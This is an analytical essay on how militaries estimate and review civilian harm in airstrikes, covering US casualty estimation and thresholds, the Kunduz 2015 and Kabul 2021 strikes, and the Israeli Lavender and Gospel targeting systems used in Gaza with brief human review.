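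The footnote should also be read with some caution. The Joint Chiefs refer to incidents, so a mistake that kills one person may count as much as one that kills fifty. The Mosul strike was not a misidentification, since the snipers were there. Larry Lewis, a researcher at CNA who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, told Defense Daily of a "systematic problem" in which strikes on buildings cause casualties that nobody anticipated during approval. Those deaths are the hardest to see from the air, so the feedback behind the footnote may have missed many of them.

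### Whether the estimates are accurate

The method combines a prediction of a weapon's effects with a prediction of how many people are present, and the evidence for the first is much better. The Joint Chiefs can draw on weapons tests, physical models and observations from combat to predict what a weapon will do to a wall or a person at a given distance. But analysts often have only a table of averages to predict how many people are behind the wall, which limits the accuracy of any formula that multiplies the two predictions.

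Comparing predictions with outcomes would show how accurate the estimates are. For example, if analysts predicted no civilian casualties in 200 strikes, a reviewer could count how many of those strikes killed civilians. *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 Just Security article that Lewis co-wrote, complains that nobody had ever calibrated the formal process this way, although the 2010 study had already called for it. The article allows that analysts may overestimate harm in some situations and underestimate it in others. If they overestimate it, commanders are passing up lawful attacks for no benefit to anyone, so the armed forces have their own reasons to want the comparison.

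The Pentagon disagreed when Defense Daily asked, saying that it routinely updates the method using analysis of weapons and strikes. A spokesman, Mike Howard, said it was generally not practical to isolate one software tool's effect on civilian casualties because many other factors affect them, including the enemy's actions. Lewis replied that such statistics were both practical and necessary, given the differences already visible between predicted and actual harm. Lewis has the better argument. It is hard to show that a tool *reduces* casualties, as Howard's point explains, because that requires knowing what would have happened without it. But checking whether predictions tend to match actual casualties requires only the predictions and a decent count afterwards.

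Getting a decent count is harder. Garlasco said that ground investigations stopped in 2015 and that the military either never compares expected deaths with actual ones or does so too poorly to learn anything. *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), from the policy research organisation RAND, describes poor record-keeping. Commands kept strike data in separate spreadsheets, and one officer knew that data were missing but could not say how much. In one case, officials could not open the damage assessment because they had no access to the classified network it was on. In another, an official had to fly to a different country to watch the video of a strike.

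Lewis told PBS that the military objects to more thorough checking because it lacks the resources and because the work would put its troops at risk. He suggested combining the military's video with information from outside groups, which would also make the check more independent. If drone video did not show people in a basement before a strike, it probably will not show them under the rubble afterwards, so a count from the same video would repeat the estimate's error and make the estimation method seem accurate. According to Just Security's article, low counts after strikes also encourage low estimates before the next ones.

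Comparing predictions with outcomes would also be biased, because outcomes exist only for attacks that took place. If an analyst predicts 40 casualties and the commander cancels the attack, nobody learns whether the building was empty. Anyone calibrating the method would need to study some cancelled targets too, perhaps by watching who comes and goes for a few days.

The 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria, is the closest thing to a large-scale test. According to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022), RAND found that a lack of good intelligence and conditions on the ground were major causes of civilian casualties, and that the Defense Department had followed its own policies. If both findings are right, following the procedure more faithfully would not have helped much. The coalition counted 178 civilians killed, far below other estimates. *Military's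 Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) reports that RAND also found the coalition paid close attention to the casualty risk of each strike but largely ignored the long-term effect on people's livelihoods. Because each estimate covers only one attack, a thousand attacks can each stay within their limits and together make a city unlivable.

This evidence shows that the United States had used the method for years without publishing any measure of its accuracy, and apparently without having one. It does not prove that the estimates are usually wrong, because correct predictions of no casualties rarely make the news, so the public record consists mostly of failures.

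Analysts qualify in a five-day course by scoring at least 80% on each of two exams, according to the Joint Targeting School. The exams test whether students know the method and can apply it correctly, so someone could score 100% and still be badly wrong about how many people are in a building if the table is wrong.

Software has made the calculation faster and more automatic, but when Defense Daily looked into the Pentagon's main tool, the Pentagon had released nothing on whether it reduced casualties. In 2018, Just Security suggested using Project Maven and other machine learning to improve the estimates, for example by finding patterns in where civilians gather. That could help with the density problem, which comes largely from stale data. But a model trained on the military's own casualty counts would learn to predict only the casualties that drones can see, so its estimates could be too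 low even if they matched the records almost perfectly.

### The casualty threshold and its removal

In 2018 the Pentagon removed the casualty threshold from its doctrine, though few people outside the military noticed at the time. Howard explained to Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful".

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who led a Predator drone cell in 2001, traced the threshold to the first night of the war in Afghanistan. His crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four unidentified people were nearby, whom Gersten believed to be bodyguards. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that a general could point to a limit of six, count four people and go ahead. On this account, the threshold began partly as a way to overrule lawyers, though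 human rights groups later defended it.

The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, though according to Gersten it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Commanders relaxed the rules at the end of 2016.

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch supports thresholds as a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about acceptable harm before a campaign begins. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, said that commanders who rely on air power are often too far removed from the people below and need checks, and that lower thresholds lead to better outcomes for civilians. That is plausible, but commanders may also set lower thresholds where the fighting is lighter, so a comparison would have to account for the intensity of the battle.

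The critics have different reasons. Gersten thinks a fixed number cannot capture the confusion of combat, and that commanders train their whole careers to make this judgment. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a threshold of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and prolongs wars, which gives a group like the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Garlasco, who does not favour loose rules, thought the threshold served little purpose because nobody could trust the estimates. He preferred a broader programme of training, planning, investigation and compensation to reduce civilian harm.

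Deptula's argument is really against setting the threshold at zero and treating it as a ban. A threshold only determines who decides, so a higher commander can still approve a strike above it. Approval seems to have been easy to get. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15, and said Austin told him to use his own judgment "100 times out of 100". Gersten may have asked only when he had a strong case, but a commander who never refuses, and knows only what the caller tells him over the phone, provides little check.

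Garlasco's objection is more serious, but it supports calibrating the estimates more than dropping the threshold. Commanders would still receive estimates without a threshold, and dropping it would not make them more accurate. A threshold can also be useful with inaccurate estimates, as long as they rank attacks in roughly the right order. If every estimate were half the true figure, a threshold of 5 would work like a threshold of 10 and would still send the most dangerous attacks up the chain of command. It would fail when an analyst expects nobody in a building that holds a hundred people, as in Mosul, but a commander's unaided judgment failed there too.

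The best argument against thresholds is that people may treat the number as an allowance. Gersten's story about six and four follows that logic. The law requires a commander to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage in every attack, and two deaths can be excessive if the target has little military value. Sending some decisions to a higher authority is compatible with that duty, unless commanders assume that any attack below the threshold is acceptable.

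## Kunduz 2015 and Kabul 2021: strikes made under time pressure

These reviews and estimates take time, but the chance to attack some targets is brief. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff find too late for the normal plan, or that change after planners have finished. Two American attacks in Afghanistan show how it can go wrong. In October 2015 an aircraft fired on a hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour. Its crew lacked information that other people had. In August 2021 a missile killed ten civilians in Kabul, after the team had watched its target for eight hours.

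### What happens to the checks

Most planning cycles for air attacks take about 72 to 96 hours. For targets that turn up in between, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps, which a team may have to finish in minutes:

1. Find: detect a possible target.
2. Fix: positively identify it and establish exactly where it is.
3. Track: keep it in view, and go back to an earlier step if contact is lost.
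4. Target: check the restrictions, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon and get approval.
5. Engage: confirm that the target is hostile and order the attack.
6. Assess: find out whether the attack had the desired effect.

According to the U.S. Air Force, the steps in dynamic targeting are the same in substance as those in deliberate targeting, but their timing differs. That is roughly true of validation but not of vetting.

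| Check | Planned target | Target found late |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | Ten working days, or 48 hours if urgent | No corresponding step |
| Validation | A separate review with a legal adviser | Part of the "target" step |
| Approval | A board ranks the targets and a commander approves the list | Part of the "target" step, often delegated |
| No-strike list | Compared with target lists repeatedly | Part of the "target" step |
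| Civilian harm | Up to five levels of analysis | Part of the "target" step |
| Positive identification | During development and again before attack | At "fix" and again at "engage", perhaps minutes apart |

The "target" step therefore includes most of the work that several offices do for a planned attack, and the Air Force warns that it can take the longest of all the steps. The Air Force recommends doing some of this work at the same time as other steps. That saves time, but anyone who estimates civilian harm while colleagues are still identifying the target has to assume the identification will be correct.

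The Air Force also prefers to have one team handle all dynamic targets, because separate teams might not share information. This is sensible for coordination, but it makes an independent check less likely, since everyone hears the same theory about the target from the start. An armed drone can shorten the process further because the same aircraft can find a target and attack it, so the crew may finish several steps almost at once, without lengthy coordination or approval.

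The Air Force warns that under time pressure, planners may give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of attack, which can increase the harm to civilians, and that a commander may accept more risk when the threat is grave. The best remedy it offers is to settle priorities, rules of engagement and acceptable risk before any target appears.

### Field estimation and self-defence

If there is no time for formal estimation, staff can use field estimation, in which, roughly, people on the spot judge the danger from what they can see and what they know about the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode. They require the armed services to send trained estimators with deploying forces, so a lack of trained people should seldom be the reason for using field estimation. The term "degraded" is useful because commanders can tell from it that the estimate should be trusted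 less than a formal one, as long as staff include the term when they pass on the number.

Self-defence gives commanders more latitude. Under the standing US rules of engagement, a commander may use force against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent without first asking a higher authority. The threat must be imminent, but under those rules imminent need not mean immediate.

It is unreasonable to expect soldiers under fire to wait for a committee to complete its checks. Skipping those checks is harder to justify when the threat is an inference about a stranger's plans, because the justification then depends on an identification that the checks might have shown to be wrong.

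### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

The Taliban had captured Kunduz a few days earlier, and US Special Forces were helping Afghan troops retake it. An AC-130U gunship, an aircraft that circles its target and fires from one side, was supposed to attack a Taliban-controlled building but instead attacked a trauma hospital about 400 metres away.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital and had given its coordinates to several US officials. The no-strike database listed it correctly, but according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the crew could not readily access the database during the attack. The investigators concluded that neither the crew nor the soldiers on the ground knew they were attacking a hospital. The hospital had no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily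 see at night.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described the earlier mistakes to reporters in November 2015. The aircraft had taken off early, without the usual briefing, to help troops in a fight. Its electronic systems then failed, so the crew couldn't send video or exchange electronic messages. They believed someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved farther away, which made their aiming less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the Taliban building, their sensors pointed at an open field. They looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description they had, and found the hospital.

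The crew then had a chance to correct the mistake. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates led the sensors to the right building, but the description generally matched the hospital. After an exchange involving the ground commander and the controller who directed air attacks, the crew turned their weapons back to the hospital.

The two separate ways of finding the target had disagreed, which should have stopped the attack until somebody could explain why. The description was also weaker evidence than the coordinates, because it could fit many large buildings and they belonged to only one.

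| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:07 a.m. | The crew tell their headquarters that they are about to fire, and give the hospital's coordinates |
| About 2:08 | Firing begins |
| About 2:19 | MSF staff begin telling US officials that the hospital is under attack |
| About 2:38 | The Special Forces commander realises the mistake and halts the attack |

The 2:07 message comes from Campbell's account, and the other times from the U.S. Central Command summary. Campbell described how the strike ended slightly differently, saying the aircraft had already stopped firing when the commander understood what had happened.

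The headquarters had both the coordinates and the no-strike list, but in the minute before the attack nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on the list. Of the checks missed that night, this was the easiest, because a computer can compare coordinates with a list in well under a second and the comparison requires no judgment about the enemy. An automatic comparison could have worked as a stop rule even if everyone involved was tired and busy.

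MSF's calls took much longer to have an effect. Because there was fighting all around Kunduz, the officials who took them did not at first know who was firing at the hospital, and the warning had to pass through several levels of command. It took about 19 minutes to reach someone who understood it, and the firing lasted half an hour in all. The investigators judged several people's actions in this period inadequate.

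The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) later raised its own count and reports 42 people killed, 14 of them its staff. The investigation identified 16 service members whose conduct might warrant discipline, and the penalties included removal from command and letters of reprimand. Campbell concluded that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but that their failures were not war crimes because they were unintentional.

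### Kabul, 29 August 2021

During the American evacuation of Kabul, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, attacked the airport and killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. Three days later, US forces killed Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for an American humanitarian organisation, along with two other men and seven children.

General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, explained the strike in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before it, US leaders in Kabul had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. Other intelligence pointed to a compound where ISIS-K was thought to be planning attacks, and as many as six drones watched the compound.

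At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived at the compound. Two men got out, met a third and received a bag from him. From then on a strike cell followed the car. The cell was in Qatar, according to Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*.

The car picked up another man with a bag and reached an office of Nutrition and Education International, Ahmadi's employer, at 9:35. The men unloaded bags and jugs there late in the morning. At about the same time, the Americans learned from a secret source that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon the men loaded the boot with objects that the Americans took to be explosives. *The New York Times* later obtained security-camera footage from the office that showed Ahmadi and a colleague filling water containers.

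Ahmadi dropped off his passengers and at 4:51 p.m. backed into the compound where his family lived, about three kilometres from the airport. A man walked up to the car, the cell judged him to be a co-conspirator, and the missile hit at 4:53.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises a classified review by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's Inspector General. He interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He found that they had sincerely believed the threat was real, and he blamed the deaths on "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He found no violation of law and called the failure "an aggregate process breakdown", as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul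 drone strike* (2021).

### Why eight hours of watching did not help

Evidence should change a belief only to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the driver left the first compound, the odds that he was a bomber were 1 to 10. The cell then saw six suspicious things, such as bags, jugs and a loaded boot. If analysts treated each as twice as likely for a bomber as for an aid worker, the odds would rise 64-fold (2⁶) to 6.4 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

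But an aid worker also gives colleagues lifts, carries bags and loads his car. If each observation was equally likely whether or not the man was a threat, the odds should have stayed at 1 to 10, however long the cell watched. The error at each step would have been small, so the cell might not have noticed it. Another hour of watching would have made the total error worse by giving the cell more ordinary actions to misread.

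The threat reports created a similar danger. Sixty reports in 36 hours is one every 36 minutes, or about 13 during the eight hours of surveillance. If each had a one-in-ten chance of seeming to fit something an innocent driver was doing, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. The match with the report about supplies could therefore easily have been a coincidence. Software that compared every report with every car in Kabul would find more such coincidences and find them faster.

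Checking the office would have been a better test. McKenzie said in September that the Americans "now know" it belonged to the aid organisation, which implies that the strike cell did not know this at the time. The car first arrived there more than seven hours before the strike. If someone had used part of that time to find out who worked in the building, the strike cell would have had an independent check, and the answer might have made the bags and jugs look ordinary.

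McKenzie maintained that the first compound was an ISIS-K site, and pointed out that rockets aimed at the airport came from there or nearby the next day. He may have been right about the compound, but that would not mean everyone who visited it was a threat. The strike cell had too few drones, so believing in this lead meant following other people less closely, which reduced its chances of finding a better one.

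### What the cell saw too late

The strike cell reported two adult men at the scene, one in the car and one outside it. According to NBC News' *Pentagon review found that footage showed child present minutes before U.S. drone*, video showed at least one child there two minutes before the launch, at about the time the car pulled in. Said told reporters that the child was not obvious and that a viewer had to be looking for one.

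The cell tried to limit the harm by waiting until the car had parked and using a single missile set to explode inside it. These were proper precautions against hitting neighbours and passers-by, but they could not protect Ahmadi or the children close to him. The cell could have expected a child to be at a family compound at five in the afternoon even without seeing one. A table of average population densities, though flawed, would have included people indoors whom the cameras could not see.

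McKenzie described the attack as "not a rushed strike" but also spoke of "extreme time pressure". He said the cell would have studied the site's normal pattern of life before a planned attack, but had no chance to do so here. Both descriptions can be right, because the cell had a whole working day to identify the driver but only two minutes to find out who was at his last stop.

A rough calculation helps explain why commanders were willing to act. The mistaken strike in Kabul killed 10 people, and the bombing before it had killed at least 183. If hitting a real bomber were certain to prevent another attack that deadly, a strike would on average save more lives than it took whenever the chance that the driver was a bomber exceeded 10 ÷ 193, or about 5%.

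This is the best argument for giving commanders wide latitude, but it has two serious weaknesses. The law does not allow an attack on someone who is probably a civilian just because such attacks would save lives on average. The count also assumes that a strike was the only protection. US forces had already closed the airport gates for a time, which left fewer people within a bomber's reach, and they might have stopped the car in other ways if it had approached.

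### Which errors were due to lack of time

| Error | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|
| Kunduz: the crew left without a proper briefing | Yes, though loading the no-strike list in advance could have saved the hospital without delaying take-off |
| Kunduz: the crew trusted the description over the coordinates | Probably not without a rule to stop when the two disagreed |
| Kunduz: headquarters did not recognise the coordinates | Perhaps, but an automatic comparison would have needed no extra time |
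| Kunduz: MSF's warning took 19 minutes to have an effect | No, it needed a direct line to someone who could stop the attack |
| Kabul: the cell misread bags, jugs and water containers | No, unless somebody looked for a different kind of evidence |
| Kabul: the cell did not know whose office it was watching | No, it already had seven hours |
| Kabul: the cell missed the child | Probably, if someone had used the time to look for children |

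Some of these judgments are debatable, since fatigue leads to worse choices and the Kunduz investigators listed it among the causes. But a longer deadline alone would clearly have fixed only a few of the errors. Preventing most of the others required work before the attack, such as loading a list or agreeing whom MSF should phone.

The Department of Defense stresses that Said had far more time than the strike cell. That is a fair warning against judging the cell in hindsight, especially about the child. It is a weaker excuse for misreading the car, because Said worked from the same data and intelligence, and the cell needed another plausible explanation more than weeks of study.

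### People assigned to disagree

Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during an operation and a review of how strike teams check for civilians. He told reporters that one way to counter the bias was to have a red team, a person or group, sit with the strike cell and question its conclusions.

In Kabul, a red team could have addressed the error directly by asking how likely each observation would be if the driver were an aid worker. Asking this takes little time, and it may be easier for someone whose job is to ask it than for a junior analyst who would have to contradict a room full of colleagues.

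However, a red team that sees only the cell's video and reports starts with the same wrong tip. To check the cell's work independently, it would need the power to request new evidence, such as the name of an office's occupant. It would also need the power to delay a strike until someone had answered its objection, or at least a guarantee that the commander would hear the objection.

The role can also become a formality, either because the challenger objects to every strike and commanders soon stop listening, or because the challenger never objects. Commands could test for this by occasionally inserting a known false target into an exercise and recording how often the red team catches it. The same exercises should include real targets, because a team can catch every false one by rejecting everything.

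### Checking after the strike

The "assess" step is supposed to provide feedback, but as the U.S. Air Force describes it, staff judge whether the attack had the desired effect and whether to attack again. A strike that destroys a car passes that test even if the driver was not a terrorist.

The first assessment of the Kabul strike repeated the mistake. At a briefing the next day, Major General Hank Taylor of the Joint Staff cited significant secondary explosions as a sign that the car had carried explosives (CNN, 2021). Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car, though it could not rule out a small amount of explosive. The assessors already believed the car held a bomb, so they took the secondary explosions as proof.

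Central Command acknowledged possible civilian casualties about six hours after the Kabul strike, but defended the attack until McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, 19 days after the strike. In the meantime, relatives and journalists supplied evidence the drones had not collected. The hospital in Kunduz could at least phone American officials during the attack, which most people under attack cannot do.

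In August 2022 the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had ordered that January. It called for red teams and other steps against misidentification and bias, specialist staff in the commands, and common standards for investigating harm. It also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and help commanders use them. This addressed a weakness, because a strike cell that never learns about its mistakes will keep trusting the signs that misled it.

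The Pentagon began dismantling the programme in 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It moved to close the centre and the office responsible for the policy, and cut staff. Congress had written the centre into law, so the department could shrink it but not lawfully abolish it on its own. A later strike, on a school in Minab in 2026, raised the question of what harm the cuts had done.

Hegseth argued more broadly that the armed forces should concentrate on fighting and lethality, and that overbearing rules of engagement restricted the people doing the fighting. This argument has some merit. Each additional review can delay an attack, and a delay after the airport bombing could have led to many deaths. A commander who fears an investigation may also hesitate when troops need help.

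Critics of the cuts answer that protecting civilians makes attacks more effective, because a force that hits the wrong target wastes a weapon and leaves the right target alone. The Kabul strike supports their argument, because while the drones followed Ahmadi, they were not following whoever was preparing to fire rockets at the airport the next day.

The argument about speed also applies to only part of the programme. A red team can delay a strike, but an investigation afterwards or a specialist's update to the no-strike list months before cannot. If speed were the main concern, the Pentagon could have simplified the reviews during an attack and kept the people who study the results of attacks.

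## Gaza: brief human review of machine-generated target lists

An Israeli intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a computer system had marked as a militant. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that they choose targets this way. By comparison, a team in Kabul watched one man for eight hours and still misidentified him.

The war began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed around 1,200 people. About two days later Herzi Halevi, then head of the Israeli military, told the cabinet that Israeli aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) takes this exchange from an Israeli newspaper. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000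 targets in 35 days. That is about 430 a day, and more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014.

In a 2021 book, an author using the name "Brigadier General Y.S." complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and proposed a machine that could generate thousands of them during a war. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) identifies the author as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from this investigation, which Abraham wrote for the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call.

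### What Lavender and the Gospel do

Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group or be close to one, according to Woodcock and Rehak in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Woodcock is a researcher in international law and Rehak is a computer scientist. They list phone locations, payments, drone footage and family relationships among the data it uses. Wood and colleagues also list calling patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence.

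Rehak describes the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with a few confirmed militants and a very large number of unclassified people. The program finds statistical patterns among the confirmed militants and scores everyone else by resemblance to them. Because the data contain no confirmed civilians, the program has little basis for distinguishing a militant from, say, a police officer who phones many of the same people.

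Somebody then chooses a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. The length of the list therefore depends partly on that choice. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less than those already on the list.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other objects as targets. According to RUSI, a British defence research institute, a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts combines drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data. It reportedly uses the Gospel to turn this material into targets much faster than analysts could. Rehak says there is much less information about the Gospel than about Lavender. The officers' claim about 20-second reviews concerns Lavender, so it is not evidence of how carefully anyone checked the buildings the Gospel proposed.

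The IDF (2024, last updated October 2026) describes both systems as aids for analysts. The Gospel suggests objects for closer review. Lavender is a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike.

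In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This directly contradicts the description of Lavender as a scoring system. Calling Lavender a database would not contradict that description by itself, since a database can include a score for each person.

### Two accounts of the human review

Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. Abraham reports that the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

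The officers also said that the army usually attacked these people at home, often at night with their families present. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked them and showed when they had gone home.

| | The officers, as reported by Abraham | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender's output | Suspected militants, treated "as if it were a human decision" | Organised intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack |
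| Human review | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account, to make sure the target was male | Independent examination by an analyst, then approval by an intelligence officer |
| Grounds for trusting the output | A sample check showing 90% accuracy | None sufficient, however accurate the tool |
| Civilian deaths allowed | 15 or 20 for a junior militant, over 100 for some commanders | No fixed number, and a separate assessment for each strike |

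Much of the IDF's denial concerns its rules, while the officers describe what people did. Both could be right, because an army can require careful examination while some officers skip it in the first weeks of a war. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes the army as insisting that AI has never "independently selected targets". That does not address the officers' claim that the people working with Lavender did very little.

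The IDF's written rule is also weaker than the word "independent" suggests. An analyst examines a suggestion from the Gospel using the sources behind it, and adds other information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". If one of the original sources is wrong, an analyst could spend an hour following the procedure and still repeat the system's error.

Ben Kimon's article concerns *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham and Rachel Szor released in September 2026 and named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), a military official who had not seen the full film replied to it. The official described seven stages of targeting: intelligence analysis, verification by a separate intelligence officer, operational planning, legal review, a commander's decision, a last check before the strike and a review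 afterwards. In the official's view, the people interviewed had worked only in the first stage and could not know what happened later.

This is a good objection to some of the film's claims about casualties, because an analyst might expect 30 deaths without learning that planners later chose a smaller weapon or waited for the neighbours to leave. But it does little to weaken the claims about how analysts reviewed names, since those who did the work are most likely to know. Most of the later stages would also miss a wrong name. The second stage should test the identification, and surveillance just before the strike might expose a mistake, but lawyers and planners largely have to accept the name they are given.

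The official also suggested that an interviewee had mistaken a casualty threshold, above which a higher commander must approve a strike, for permission to kill that number of civilians. This is plausible, because American thresholds worked this way. But if an officer could approve a strike expected to kill 20 civilians without asking anyone, the threshold would differ from such permission in practice only if the officer weighed each case.

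### What the reported figures imply

If 10% of the 37,000 names on the list were wrong, 3,700 people did not belong on it. Reviewing every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours. Ten people working eight-hour days could finish in under three days.

The 37,000 figure counts people the system marked at its peak, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of a normal case, so other officers may have taken longer.

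Checking that a target is male would remove few errors. If 5% of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women, the check would catch 185 and leave 3,515. It can't distinguish a male militant from a male civilian, which is the main thing a reviewer needs to do.

Reviewing every name for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, or about eight working days for 300 analysts. The targeting directorate had hundreds of soldiers and analysts, though they also had other work. Difficult cases might need more than half an hour. If the officers' account is right, the main alternative to a 20-second review was a slower start to the attacks on junior militants.

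The 90% figure also measures only whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, not whether that person was at home when the bomb fell. If a hypothetical 80% of locations were correct, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, only 72% of attacks (0.9 × 0.8) would hit the right person. The filmmakers told Screen Daily that the army sometimes bombed the wrong house or a house whose intended target was absent.

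The evidence of a target's location could be weak. In *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026), officers say that the army would bomb a house because a child's phone had picked up the words "daddy's home", which are also fairly good evidence that a child is in the house.

The reported casualty allowances are upper limits on civilian deaths for each target, so multiplying them by the number of targets does not predict a death toll. Szor spoke to Screen Daily of 40,000 targets with at least 20 civilian deaths allowed for each, or at least 800,000 in total. Gaza's health authorities had recorded more than 73,000 deaths from all causes in the war by September 2026. Even if that count misses many bodies under the rubble, the army cannot have attacked all 40,000 people and used the full allowance each time.

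It still matters when a name is wrong. A commander may accept civilian deaths only in proportion to the military advantage, and killing a man who is not a militant brings none. If the army attacked the home of one of the 3,700, no military advantage would justify his relatives' deaths, however carefully someone had estimated their number.

### A sample in place of a full check

According to the officers, staff checked several hundred names properly, and the army used the result to justify hardly checking the rest. One officer told Abraham that the army treated mistakes statistically.

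Factories routinely test a sample instead of every item. An inspector tests 200 light bulbs from a batch of 10,000, and if few enough fail, the factory ships the batch. This is sensible even though the inspector never learns which of the untested bulbs are duds, because the machines keep making the same bulbs, the inspector picks at random, and a customer with a dud can get another.

Conditions in Gaza were much less stable. Wood and colleagues list frequent changes of residence among the features that raise a person's score. Before the war, this feature might have helped distinguish a militant in hiding from an ordinary family, but it would have been little help once much of the population had fled their homes. The army may have removed the feature or given it less weight, but it has not published how the scores changed during the war.

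The threshold could change too. Suppose staff sampled a list of 20,000 names that was 90% accurate. Commanders then wanted more targets, so somebody lowered the threshold and added 17,000 names, of which 60% were right. The longer list would contain 2,000 + 6,800 = 8,800 wrong names and be 76% accurate. Anyone who still applied the 90% figure from the original sample would report only 3,700 wrong names.

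If staff checked a properly random sample of 400 names and found 90% correct, the usual margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, which means between roughly 2,600 and 4,800 wrong names on a list of 37,000. How the staff judged a name correct is a worse problem. If they looked it up in the same intelligence that Lavender used, they measured agreement with the records rather than accuracy. They also reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a name they counted as correct could belong to a ministry clerk, who would normally be a civilian.

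The best argument for tolerating a 10% error rate is that people make mistakes too, especially when they are angry. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* quotes one of the six officers in the Guardian's report, who trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. If human analysts working alone had got 20% of names wrong, Lavender would have been an improvement. But nobody has published the human error rate, and the comparison supports giving analysts a better starting list, not less time to check it.

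The IDF does not defend the substitution. Its procedures require an individual assessment of every strike and forbid strikes "on a category basis". The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the IDF followed these rules than about the rules themselves.

A sample check would have helped staff see where individual review was most needed. They could have sampled separately from names just above the threshold, where errors are probably most common, and repeated this every week. If 5,000 names were in the doubtful range, spending half an hour on each would take 2,500 hours, far less than reviewing the whole list that way. The other names would still need a real check, though it could take less time.

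### What the evidence since 2024 adds

The number of witnesses has grown from six to 24, but not all of their testimony is new. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the filmmakers describe their interviews and say they had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations. Abraham reported the original story and co-directed the film, and the Guardian's 2024 article used the same six officers. The film adds detail and makes it less likely that a single officer misled everyone, but it is not an independent check on how the interviewers chose their sources.

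Outsiders can't easily test the testimony. Fortune (2024) could not verify the original claims, and the IDF objected in September 2026 that nobody could confirm whether the people in the film had served. An army official weakened that objection by telling i24NEWS which stage of the process they all worked in, although the official may have inferred this from what they described.

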